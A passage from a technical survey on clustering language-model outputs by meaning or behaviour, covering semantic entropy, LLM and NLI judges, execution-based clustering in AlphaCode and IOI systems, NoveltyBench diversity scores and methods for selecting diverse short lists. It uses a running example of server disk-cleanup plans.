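−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A false merge lowers the entropy, as it did for the archive plans, and a false split raises it. For example, splitting one answer off from the cluster of six raises the entropy to 1.17 nats.

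Even with such mistakes, semantic entropy helps detect wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores shared meaning.

Software cannot use a warning sign of this kind to choose which candidates to show. The clusters of 6, 3 and 1 samples have an entropy of 0.90 nats whether the correct answer appeared six times or once. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer, as in a mathematics example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026). Chejarla measured how often this happened on six question sets. When a model's main answer was wrong, a second sample from the same model repeated the mistake 41 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the question set. A model from another family gave the same wrong answer 19 to 44 per cent of the time.

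High entropy is not always a bad sign either. If the request is "Name a continent", varied answers can all be correct, and a request for plans is usually more like this than like a trivia question. A program that chose candidates to keep entropy low would remove rare options. In the example with clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers, dropping the single answer reduces the entropy from 0.90 to 0.64 nats, but that answer may be the only safe plan.

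### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can replace the NLI classifier. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer semantically entailed the second. The model had to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", and the software applied the same rules as before. The researchers used this LLM judge for their main experiments because it agreed well with human raters. For the short answers about biographies, they used DeBERTa, which identified wrong claims better in that setting.

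An LLM judge can also follow instructions about which differences matter. For the server plans, the prompt could define two plans as different if only one of them checks the archive before deleting the originals, but as the same if they differ only in whom they notify. An NLI classifier with three fixed labels has no obvious place for such a rule. OATML found that judging whether two answers share a meaning is much easier for a language model than answering the original question, but strongly recommends checking real examples before relying on the judgements.

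Judging pairs becomes slow when there are many different candidates. A hundred plans can need up to 9,900 calls if the judge tests every pair in both directions. Alternatively, the judge can be given a numbered list of all the plans in a single prompt and assign a group label to each one. It then sees all the plans before deciding how to group them.

Each plan receives one label, so the clusters never overlap, but borderline cases remain. In the encephalitis example, the judge would still have to put "central nervous system" with "brain", with "brain and spinal cord" or in its own group, and the output would not show that the choice was close. As with greedy seeding, shuffling the list and repeating the request can reveal such cases. If the plans do not fit in one prompt, the software also has to match groups across batches.

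A judge can also label each candidate separately, which needs only one call per candidate. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by having a model record what each response compared time to. The method works well when the developer knows in advance which feature defines an option. With the server plans, a label such as "archives old records" would not distinguish the checked and unchecked versions unless the prompt also covered checking.

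### Agreement with human groupings

Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier's judgements of equivalence against 300 hand-labelled examples from each of two question sets. The classifier was right on 92.7 per cent of the trivia examples and about 95 per cent of the examples from conversations about a passage. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, only 61 of the 100 judgements they checked were right, because many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. Raising the temperature to get more variety can therefore make the answers harder to group.

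McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared entailment with embeddings directly in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. The paper is mainly about how many kinds of answer a small sample misses, but in an appendix they tested several clustering methods against human labels. They wrote 131 questions with more than one correct answer, most answerable in a few words, and generated 100 responses to each with GPT-4o-mini. One person then sorted the responses by meaning.

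The entailment methods used either GPT-4o-mini or an NLI model as the judge. The embedding methods used the encoder bge-base. Among the embedding methods, DBSCAN links responses within a chosen cosine distance into clusters, and HDBSCAN adapts to how densely the responses are packed. The table covers questions where the person found more than one meaning among the responses.

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information |
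|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, LLM judge | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, NLI model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| DBSCAN, distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| DBSCAN, distance 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| DBSCAN, distance 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| DBSCAN, distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the method and the person both joined or both kept apart. The Fowlkes–Mallows index uses only joined pairs, combining the share of the method's joins that the person also made with the share of the person's joins that the method also made. Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

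Entailment does slightly better on two of the three measures, and embeddings with a well-chosen distance do slightly better on the third. The choice of distance matters more than the choice between entailment and embeddings. Increasing the distance from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers the mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27. The best DBSCAN rows may slightly overstate DBSCAN's performance, because they are the best of four settings tried on the same questions.

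Even the highest pairwise agreement leaves many errors. With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs, so at an agreement of 0.85 the method and the person disagree on about 740 of them. The table does not show how many of these are false merges, which are the more harmful kind of error for a short list. The test also used short answers, and entailment may help less with these than with plans that differ in one important step.

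McCabe and colleagues ran their NLI model without the question, although Kuhn and colleagues had considered it essential. The model did about as well as the LLM judge, which saw the question. The question may matter less when an answer is a complete sentence, because the sentence repeats much of the question.

In autumn 2026, Chejarla checked specifically for false merges by running a small NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-small, on 297,463 pairs of short answers from two question sets. The model merged 9,812 of them. Chejarla reports that a single rater audited 200 randomly chosen merged pairs and found 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong.

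The clear errors make up 8 per cent of the sample, though the true share could be about 5 to 13 per cent from sampling error alone. In ten of the 16 errors, the model merged different short names, such as "bagpuss" with "casper" and "kiwano" with "kiwi". A larger model would probably avoid most of these. The audit covered only merged pairs, so it does not show how many answers with the same meaning the model failed to merge.

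On the same two question sets, replacing exact matching with the small NLI model made every method based on agreement between answers slightly worse at detecting errors, lowering AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The exact matching ignored capitalization, punctuation and articles. When answers are only a word or two long, this simple rule can be a better choice than a weak model for comparing meaning.

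*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) removes the entailment step. It embeds each answer together with its question and groups the embeddings using k-medoids, a relative of k-means in which the centre of each cluster is one of the answers. The method tries different numbers of clusters, rejects any result with a loose cluster, and chooses among the rest by comparing the spread within clusters with the distance between them. The central answers can also represent their clusters in a short list.

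Raveendran and colleagues' method had the highest or joint-highest AUROC for detecting wrong answers in 15 of 20 combinations of models and question sets. The margins were often small. On trivia questions answered by Falcon-7B-Instruct, for example, it scored 0.796, compared with 0.791 for semantic entropy based on entailment. They tuned two settings for each combination to maximise AUROC, which requires answers already marked right or wrong. The original method does not need such labels.

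These results show that embeddings can support a good uncertainty score, but not that the clusters match what people mean by the same answer, because the experiments did not compare them with human groupings. The procedure also splits the answers into at least two clusters unless their embeddings are practically identical, so ten paraphrases of one correct answer would usually be split. Having the same number of extra clusters for every question may have little effect on how the score ranks questions by uncertainty, but it would put repeated answers on a short list.

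### Graded similarity instead of clusters

Hard clustering records only whether two answers are the same, so it treats "Queen Elizabeth" and "Queen Elizabeth II" as just as different as "Queen Elizabeth" and "Edward VIII". Graded methods keep more information from each comparison and calculate an uncertainty score without forming clusters.

Kernel language entropy, as McCabe and colleagues describe it, starts with a network that connects every answer to every other. The classifier labels each pair in both directions, and each label scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The weight of the connection is the sum of the two scores, so two equivalent answers have a weight of 2 and two unrelated answers have a weight of 1. The two Elizabeths have a weight of 1.5 if the classifier labels the reverse direction neutral.

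The method then forms the matrix L = D − W, where W holds the connection weights and D is a diagonal matrix of each answer's total connection weight. The matrix exponential e^(−tL) spreads each answer's influence to others along strong connections, and t controls how far it spreads. The software rescales the resulting matrix so that its eigenvalues λᵢ sum to 1, then calculates the entropy −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ.

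With two answers and the default t = 0.3, the entropy is 0.54 nats if the answers are equivalent, 0.60 if one entails the other and the reverse direction is neutral, 0.65 if both directions are neutral, and 0.69 if they contradict each other. Discrete semantic entropy would be 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the other three. The graded score makes finer distinctions but is harder to interpret because even two equivalent answers do not score zero.

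Semantic nearest neighbour entropy uses pairwise similarity more directly:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ)

Here f(i, j) is the similarity of answers i and j, and τ controls how strongly the score favours close matches. The inner sum is large when answer i resembles many others, so a set of similar answers gets a low uncertainty score. McCabe and colleagues used a measure of overlapping word sequences for f. This measure needs no entailment model, but it can give a high similarity to two plans that differ only in the word "not".

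Another graded method computes a continuous count of meanings from the eigenvalues of a network of entailment probabilities, so a partly similar pair can add a fraction to the count instead of 0 or 1. McCabe and colleagues compared eleven uncertainty measures at detecting wrong answers from five models. After allowing for statistical uncertainty, this continuous count and kernel language entropy both ranked in the top three. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy ranked sixth, and ordinary semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. Grading the similarities can therefore help, but the result depends on where the similarities come from.

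A program can use graded similarities to choose a short list without clustering, for example by adding distant candidates one at a time, as StraTA does with embeddings. But kernel language entropy would give the checked and unchecked archive plans a similarity weight of 1.5, compared with 1 for two unrelated plans. A program that looked for variety would therefore tend to show only one of the archive plans, even though strict bidirectional entailment would have put them in separate clusters.

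## Grouping by what an output does

Software can run a program as well as compare its text. Two sorting programs may have no line in common and still return the same list for every input. Researchers call two programs functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs on the same inputs. They also use the term for open-ended text, but there it means that a user who has seen one answer would gain nothing from seeing the other.

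The tests can disagree. Two sorting programs may produce the same output, but if one takes a second and the other takes an hour, a user with the slow one would gain a lot from seeing the fast one. A second solution to a math problem can also be useful if it reaches the same answer by a different method. Conversely, two stories with the same plot and different character names differ as text, but someone who has read the first may gain nothing from the second.

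### Running the candidates

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that used the first test to choose entries for programming contests. A contest problem comes with a description and one or more example inputs with their correct outputs. The contest's server runs each entry on hidden tests. Li and colleagues sampled up to a million programs per problem but limited themselves to ten submissions.

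The model wrote half of the programs in Python and half in C++. The software varied the topic tags and difficulty rating in the prompt to make the programs more diverse. It then ran every program on the example tests and discarded any that gave a wrong output. This removed about 99 per cent of the programs but could still leave tens of thousands.

A second model, trained to write test inputs from problem descriptions, then supplied new inputs. Nobody knew the correct outputs, but grouping does not require them. The software ran the remaining programs on these inputs and put those with identical outputs in the same cluster. It then submitted one program from each of the ten largest clusters, starting with the largest. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it went back to the largest and took a second program.

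Starting with the largest cluster worked best. Li and colleagues suggest this is because correct programs tend to behave the same, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways. Voting relies on the same assumption, but with ten submissions, another can still be correct if the one from the largest cluster is wrong.

The gain from clustering was modest. With the largest model and a million samples, clustering raised the share of validation problems solved from 31.8 to 34.2 per cent. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, it made no clear difference at 1,000 samples but raised the share from 24.2 to 28.4 per cent at a million. Clustering would matter little at 1,000 samples if, say, 1 per cent of the programs passed the example tests, because the system could then submit all ten.

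Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode based on Gemini Pro. Filtering left an average of about 50,000 programs per problem. The software again grouped these by their outputs on generated inputs and kept the ten largest clusters, but it now used a scoring model to pick the program most likely to be correct from each cluster. AlphaCode 2 solved 43 per cent of 77 contest problems, compared with 25 per cent for the original. Better models probably account for most of the improvement, since AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's results with a million.

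Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, applied a similar method to the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. They sampled 5,000 programs for each part of each problem from gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. The model also wrote 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. They kept an input only if at least 75 per cent of the checkers approved it, and stopped once they had 100 inputs.

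Programs with identical outputs on all 100 inputs formed a cluster. An LLM judge then compared representatives of different clusters in pairs, and the software ranked the clusters by their number of wins. Within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the selected programs scored 446.75 points out of 600, just above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Submitting every sampled program would have scored 499.51, so the selection missed some of the best candidates.

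Ranking the clusters by size did about as well as choosing programs at random. Samadi and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of the problems. When few programs are correct, the largest cluster may consist of programs that make the same mistake.

Newer models can need less selection. According to Samadi and colleagues, OpenAI reached a gold-medal score on the 2024 IOI by generating up to 10,000 programs per problem and choosing among them by clustering. They report that its later model o3 did similarly well with 1,000 programs and a simpler procedure. Google DeepMind (2025) has since reported a gold-level result for Gemini at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, where it solved a problem that no university team solved.

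### What a finite set of tests misses

One differing output shows that two programs behave differently, but matching outputs on some inputs do not show that they always behave the same. If two programs differ on a fraction d of all inputs, the probability that they agree on n random inputs is

P(agree on all n) = (1 − d)ⁿ

Two programs that differ on 2 per cent of inputs will agree on 50 random ones with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the software would wrongly merge them more than a third of the time. The probability falls to 0.13 with 100 inputs and below 0.01 with 228. Rarer differences need far more tests to detect. If the programs differ on one input in a thousand, they will agree on 100 random inputs about 90 per cent of the time.

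Suppose two scripts carry out the archive plan for the full server disk, one with the check and one without. They leave the server in the same state whenever the copy succeeds. If the copy fails one time in a thousand, a hundred ordinary trial runs will probably show no difference, and the software will merge the two scripts. A single test with a deliberately damaged copy would separate them if someone thought to run it.

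Li and colleagues found that wrong programs often pass a small set of tests. They inspected by hand one solution to each of 50 problems that a model had apparently solved. With an average of 12 tests per problem, 62 per cent of the solutions were wrong. They then generated more tests, which brought the average to about 204, and removed problems that still had too few. In a new sample, 4 per cent of the solutions were wrong. A wrong program that passes every test will usually have the same outputs as a correct one, so the two would share a cluster.

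Even with the larger set of tests, another 42 per cent of the solutions were correct but too slow. Comparing outputs does not reveal differences in speed, memory use or side effects unless the software records those too.

Grouping by outputs can also cause false splits. If a problem asks for any route through a maze, two correct programs may print different routes. Two correct programs may also behave differently on an input that breaks the problem's rules, such as a negative length. Li and colleagues tolerated invalid inputs because such inputs can still help to group programs, whereas Samadi and colleagues screened them out with their checkers.

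### Judging behaviour without running the code

Running generated code requires suitable inputs, a safe environment and sometimes a private database. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can group programs by behaviour without running them. They had five models write eleven programs for each of 1,711 problems in Python, Java or the database language SQL. They then grouped the programs with a greedy algorithm like the one used for semantic entropy. One version used an NLI model, and another used an LLM judge that decided whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs.

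The NLI model failed to separate programs that behaved differently. For more than 80 per cent of the Python and SQL problems, it put all eleven programs in one cluster, so a short list based on these clusters would usually have a single entry.

The LLM judge's clusters predicted correctness much better. Bouchard and colleagues used the spread of programs across clusters to predict whether a program was correct. On Python, the judge's clusters had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for all five models, while the NLI clusters scored 0.50 to 0.53 for four models and 0.74 for the other. The average cosine similarity between code embeddings scored 0.72 to 0.80. The judge's advantage over the NLI model was smaller on Java, where the judge's clusters scored 0.63 to 0.70.

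To check the judge's decisions, Bouchard and colleagues ran programs from the most and least accurate models. They counted a cluster as pure if it had at least two members and all of them gave the same results. On Python, 96.1 per cent of clusters were pure for both models. On SQL, 96.7 per cent were pure for the more accurate model and 93.1 per cent for the less accurate one.

This check detects false merges but not false splits. If the judge put eleven identical programs in eleven clusters, no cluster would have two members to compare, so the check would detect no error. Bouchard and colleagues therefore estimated false splits separately. They grouped Python programs by their test outputs, found the judge's largest cluster within each group and counted the remaining programs as misplaced. The false-split rate was 10.3 per cent for the more accurate model and 17.9 per cent for the less accurate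 one.

For SQL, the estimates were 45.1 and 42.4 per cent. These are upper limits because they treat all correct queries to the same problem as equivalent, although two queries that pass the tests may differ on other data. If the true rate is near these limits, a short list of queries would contain many repeats.

The purity checks may also have missed some false merges. The SQL check compared only whether queries passed or failed, so two queries that failed in different ways counted as the same. The Python check compared outputs, but only on a finite set of tests, and it left out cases with runtime errors. Including those cases lowered purity to 94.7 and 93.5 per cent.

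Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Bouchard and colleagues suggest a practical compromise in which the judge proposes clusters and software runs generated tests only on the uncertain cases. For Python programs written by GPT-4o, generating ten samples cost about 3.6 cents per problem, and having the judge group them added only 0.2 to 1 cent.

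### Whether a second answer adds anything

Riddles and car recommendations cannot be run like code, so grouping them requires the second test. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They applied this definition to 1,100 requests that allow many good answers. They wrote 100 of these, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

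To automate the test, they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different, then used 1,000 to train a classifier based on DeBERTa-v3-large and 100 to test it. The software groups the answers greedily, as in semantic entropy, but compares each new answer with a random member of each cluster rather than its first member.

The paper gives two figures for the classifier's accuracy on 100 pairs, 79 per cent in the main text and 71 per cent in the appendix. Both places give the same F1 score, 0.811, which combines the share of predicted matches that are correct with the share of true matches found:

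F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors)

Here TP is the number of equivalent pairs that the classifier identified correctly. An accuracy of 79 per cent means 21 errors, and if TP is 45, the score is 90/111, or 0.811. An accuracy of 71 per cent means 29 errors, and no whole number for TP gives 0.811, the nearest possible scores being 0.810 and 0.813. The 79 per cent figure therefore fits better, although with only 100 pairs the true accuracy could easily be eight points higher or lower.

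Errors this common can distort the number of clusters considerably. If the classifier were wrong in 20 per cent of comparisons, independently each time, ten equivalent answers would form about two clusters on average, and ten different answers would form only five or six. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for counting how many options a model offers.

The checked and unchecked archive plans are different under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because an administrator who has seen only the unchecked plan would benefit from seeing the checked one. The classifier might still merge them because it was trained on answers to general chat requests, where one missing step rarely matters as much.

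NoveltyBench reports two scores. The first, distinctₖ, is the number of clusters among k answers. The second also takes quality and order into account:

utilityₖ = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

The term newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new cluster and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The quality score uᵢ, from 1 to 10, comes from a reward model that predicts how good people would consider the answer. The patience p, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.8, is the probability that a user who has read one answer asks for another. Later answers therefore count for less, and the fraction at the front rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

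For example, suppose ten answers all have quality 8 and form three clusters. If the first three answers come from different clusters, the utility is 4.37. If the second and third clusters first appear with the ninth and tenth answers, the utility is 2.33. In both cases distinct₁₀ is 3. Showing one answer from each cluster first can therefore raise utility without generating new answers.

Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per request from 20 models at a temperature of 1. The table shows the averages for seven of these models.

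| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Twelve of the 20 models, including all nine Claude, GPT and Gemini models, averaged fewer than three distinct answers. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of distinct answers but had a low utility score because many of its answers were poor.

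The NoveltyBench website lists the same utility scores as the paper, but its distinct scores are all exactly 1.00 higher. GPT-4o, for example, has 3.88 instead of 2.88. Neither source explains the difference, which leaves the ranking unchanged but changes "fewer than three" to "fewer than four".

Some of the repetition comes from sampling each answer independently. Eight of the researchers answered the 100 requests they had written, and their answers were more varied than eight independent samples from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. When the prompt included a model's earlier answers and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the human variety. Si and colleagues also listed earlier ideas in the prompt and still saw the plateau, but over thousands of ideas rather than eight answers.

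Published NoveltyBench scores for newer models are scarce. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), which collects results from several creativity benchmarks, lists NoveltyBench utility scores for older models but none for the Claude 4 models or Gemini 2.5.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. It gave an average of 3.39 distinct answers to the requests from real users and 4.70 to the 100 written by the researchers. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because they sampled eight answers instead of ten, used a temperature of 0.6 and asked the model for diverse answers.

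They also told the model to write a random string first and use it to choose an answer, which raised the averages to 5.25 and 6.19. On the researchers' requests, raising the temperature to 1.0 without the random string gave 5.57 distinct answers and a slightly higher utility, 6.03 compared with 5.92.

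## How a short list can lose an option

The administrator with the nearly full disk may never see the plan to compress the logs, for any of three reasons. The model may not have produced it, the software may have left its cluster off the short list, or its cluster may be on the list but represented by a different plan. Sampling more plans can help in the first case, but it does little in the other two, where the software already has the plan and does not show it.

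### Options the model never produced

If a kind of answer has probability p on each independent draw, the chance that n draws all miss it is

P(missed) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model proposes log compression 5 per cent of the time, the software needs 59 samples for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one such plan. If the model proposes it 1 per cent of the time, the software needs 299. The number needed is roughly 3/p, where p is the probability that a sample proposes the plan. Someone who doesn't know what is missing can't use this formula, because they can't estimate p.

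McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of missing kinds with a method from ecology, where researchers catch some animals and estimate how many species they have not caught. The method relies on kinds that appear only once. Take away any one of the twelve server plans and check whether its kind still appears among the other eleven. It does for ten of the plans, but not for log compression or for deletion without an archive. Roughly two in every twelve new plans should therefore be of a kind that the first twelve did not include. If n samples contain k kinds, and f₁ of those kinds appear once, the Good–Turing estimate is

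estimated number of kinds = kn / (n − f₁)

For the server plans this gives 5 × 12/10 = 6, so about one kind may still be missing.

That last step assumes that every kind is equally likely. Good's original quantity, 1 − f₁/n, estimates a share of probability, so the five kinds already seen would account for about 83 per cent of what the model would produce. McCabe and colleagues read it as the share of all kinds that the sample contains. If some kinds are more likely than others, the remaining 17 per cent could belong to a single kind, or to 17 kinds with a probability of 1 per cent each, which would bring the true total to 22. It is safer to conclude that about one in six further plans will be of a kind not yet seen, and to treat six as a low estimate of the total number of kinds.

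Clustering mistakes also change the estimate. If the software wrongly puts one of the three storage plans in a cluster of its own, it counts six kinds, three of them seen once, and the estimate rises to eight. If it puts all eight plans that archive or delete old records in one cluster, the estimate falls to 3.3.

The formula also gives zero missing kinds whenever no kind appears exactly once, and it divides by zero if every kind appears exactly once. McCabe and colleagues therefore use the larger of the formula's result and the continuous count of meanings, which is computed from a network of entailment probabilities. When all the samples differ, they use the continuous count alone.

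They tested this hybrid by using it to correct semantic entropy. For five models and four question sets, they compared estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100 samples. The hybrid had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and the uncorrected entropy was usually too low. This is good evidence that small samples miss some kinds of answer, though the test did not directly check the estimated number of kinds.

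Another approach is to keep the model's earlier answers in context while it generates the next one. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting several solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from Qwen3 models. Independent sampling requested one solution five times, enumeration requested several in a single reply, and iteration requested one at a time with the earlier solutions in the prompt. A larger model then reduced each solution to its arithmetic steps, such as 9 × 2 = 18. The table gives the percentage of steps in each set that were distinct and the average accuracy.

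| Model | Independent | Enumeration | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.1%; 91% | 56.1%; 90% | 60.0%; 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7%; 91% | 64.1%; 90% | 79.8%; 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5%; 94% | 57.1%; 92% | 59.3%; 73% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.7%; 92% | 61.2%; 90% | 55.6%; 89% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.7%; 89% | 64.5%; 73% | 62.0%; 87% |

For every model, iteration produced more varied steps than independent sampling. It usually lowered accuracy by at most four points, but Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 21. Troshin and colleagues attribute part of such losses to software that failed to parse the answers.

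The enumeration figures make the solutions look more varied than they are because the models listed only about two to four per reply, and a smaller set has less room for repetition. If every solution used the same steps, two solutions would score 50 per cent and five would score 20 per cent. Each problem also has only one correct answer, so the extra variety is in how the solutions reach it.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, for questions with many answers, requesting all the answers in one prompt gave a more diverse set than requesting one or two at a time. The best model also varied by question. The researchers called a model dominant on a request if its answers scored at least 5 per cent higher on coverage than any other model's. On NoveltyBench's requests from real users, 30 per cent had no dominant model, and more than five models were each dominant on at least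 5 per cent of the requests. A second model may therefore supply options that the first rarely gives.

The two formulas above assume independent draws, so they don't suit answers from enumeration or iteration. A model that avoids repeats will produce mostly kinds that appear once. The Good–Turing estimate then becomes huge or undefined, even if the model has few new kinds left to produce.

### Clusters left off the list

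Voting keeps only the largest cluster, while diverse best-of-n selection keeps one member from each of several clusters. AlphaCode falls between the two, submitting one program from each of its ten largest clusters.

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) extends voting to long texts that never match exactly. Its software measures word overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. It adds the similarities for single words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of three. "Archive the old records, check the copy, then delete the originals" scores 0.78 + 0.55 + 0.36 = 1.69 out of a possible 3 against the same sentence without "check the copy", and 0.07 against "Add a disk to the server".

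These scores become the weights of links between answers. The software splits the answers into two groups where the links are weak, keeps the larger group and repeats. It stops when the best split would cut too much of the link weight, then returns the answer with the strongest links to the rest of its group. With the server plans, each split discards whole options, and the two kinds of archive plan are likely to stay in the same group until the end.

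Choi and Li tested ModeX on three tasks. The table gives results with a Qwen model and 16 samples per task.

| Task and measure | Average single answer | ModeX |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries: overlap of single words with a reference | 33.0 | 34.3 |
| Programming: share of problems solved | 69.9% | 75.6% |
| Mathematics: share of answers correct | 71.0% | 78.0% |

On the mathematics problems, a separate reward model that picked the best of the 16 answers reached 82 per cent. With Llama models, a simpler rule, picking the answer whose words were on average most probable under the model, did about as well as ModeX. It solved 33.5 per cent of the programming problems, compared with 32.3 for ModeX, and 48.0 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 49.3.

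All these figures are scores for the one answer the software returns, so they can't show whether it discarded a useful alternative. Choi and Li acknowledge that word overlap may reject a good paraphrase and that ModeX will reinforce an error most of the samples share.

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tested a similar method that uses embeddings, called semantic cluster voting. They sampled up to 64 answers per prompt from models with two to three billion parameters and grouped them by average linkage. They stopped merging at the largest jump in distance between consecutive merges, rather than at a fixed threshold. On mathematics problems, they grouped only the final answers and returned the most common answer in the largest cluster. On other prompts, they grouped whole responses and returned the most central one.

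With 32 samples, voting raised accuracy on 200 mathematics problems from 59 to 67.5 per cent. On 120 open-ended prompts, where GPT-4o-mini judged quality on a ten-point scale, voting added at most 0.30 points for any of the three models. Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the small gain to the answers' lack of variety. On 73 of the prompts, the largest cluster held at least 95 per cent of the answers. Voting without clustering did equally well.

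Some of those large clusters may contain more than one option. For "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 answers opened in the same way but listed different factors to consider, and 98 per cent of them were put in one cluster. Ahmed and Elafifi accept that embeddings of whole responses can miss differences in content when the responses share a template. The rule for choosing the threshold could also group different options together, since a single odd answer can produce the largest jump and leave all the others in one cluster. However, their overall result was the same with a fixed threshold.

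They also warn that, where reasonable people differ, voting systematically discards the minority view, and the user gets no sign that the software made a choice. The administrator would see the checked archive plan and have no reason to suspect that the model had also generated a plan to add storage. A note that four other kinds of plan exist would take little space.

In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used Qwen-2.5-3B to generate 100 answers to each problem in two sets of reasoning problems, one of them grade-school mathematics. To select a diverse subset, they grouped the answers' embeddings using k-means and kept the most probable answer from each cluster. They then measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one kept answer was correct.

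With 25 answers kept out of 100, coverage reached 95 per cent, compared with 92 per cent when the 25 most probable answers were kept. With only three kept, which is closer to a real short list, the advantage was three to four percentage points. Coverage counts a problem as solved even if the other 24 answers are wrong, so it suits cases where the reader or another program can recognise the right answer. An administrator can perhaps recognise the right plan for a disk, but would find it harder to recognise the right answer to an unfamiliar medical question.

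Generating 100 answers to keep a few takes a lot of compute, so the main method from Shi and colleagues makes the answers differ as the model writes them. It develops several groups of partial answers at once and gives each group its own direction in the embedding space. Later, it favours continuations that move away from the other groups, as long as their probability stays above a minimum. With 25 answers, this improved coverage over existing methods by 1.4 to 5.2 per cent, depending on the task.

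Diverse selection must still drop options when there are more clusters than places on the short list. If the list has three places and the software fills them by cluster size, it shows the checked archive, added storage and the unchecked archive. It drops log compression, although log compression differs far more from the checked archive than the unchecked archive does.

A rule that accounts for difference as well as quality can make a better choice. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* makes the probability of selecting a set proportional to the squared volume spanned by its quality-scaled embeddings. For two plans with quality a and b and cosine similarity s, the squared volume is a²b²(1 − s²). If both archive plans have quality 1 and their similarity is 0.95, their squared volume is 0.10. If log compression has quality 0.6 and a similarity of 0.30 to the checked archive,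 that pair has a squared volume of 0.33, so the rule is over three times as likely to select it. The rule still needs the quality score because rewarding difference alone could select the plan that deletes everything.

### Options behind another representative

A list that shows only one answer from each cluster can leave out other answers in that cluster. Shi and colleagues give an example about the largest possible size of a marching band. Of 100 answers, 22 were correct, and nine of the ten clusters contained at least one of them. The most probable answer was correct in only five of those nine clusters, so in the other four a wrong answer took the place of a correct one.

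Probability is therefore an imperfect way to choose a representative. Shi and colleagues found that very improbable answers were usually wrong, but that above a moderate probability, more probable answers were not much more likely to be correct. Words late in a text also tend to get higher probabilities because the model has more context, and this favours longer answers. Shi and colleagues recommend using probability to reject the worst answers rather than to choose the most probable one.

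The medoid, the member with the highest average similarity to the rest of its cluster, avoids this problem but can be a compromise between the other members. Suppose the software puts all eight server plans that archive or delete old records in one cluster. Five make a copy and check it, two make a copy without checking it, and one deletes the records without making a copy. In this invented example, the similarity is 0.95 between two plans of the same kind, 0.90 between a checked and an unchecked plan, 0.80 between an unchecked plan and the deletion plan, and 0.70 between a checked plan and the deletion plan.

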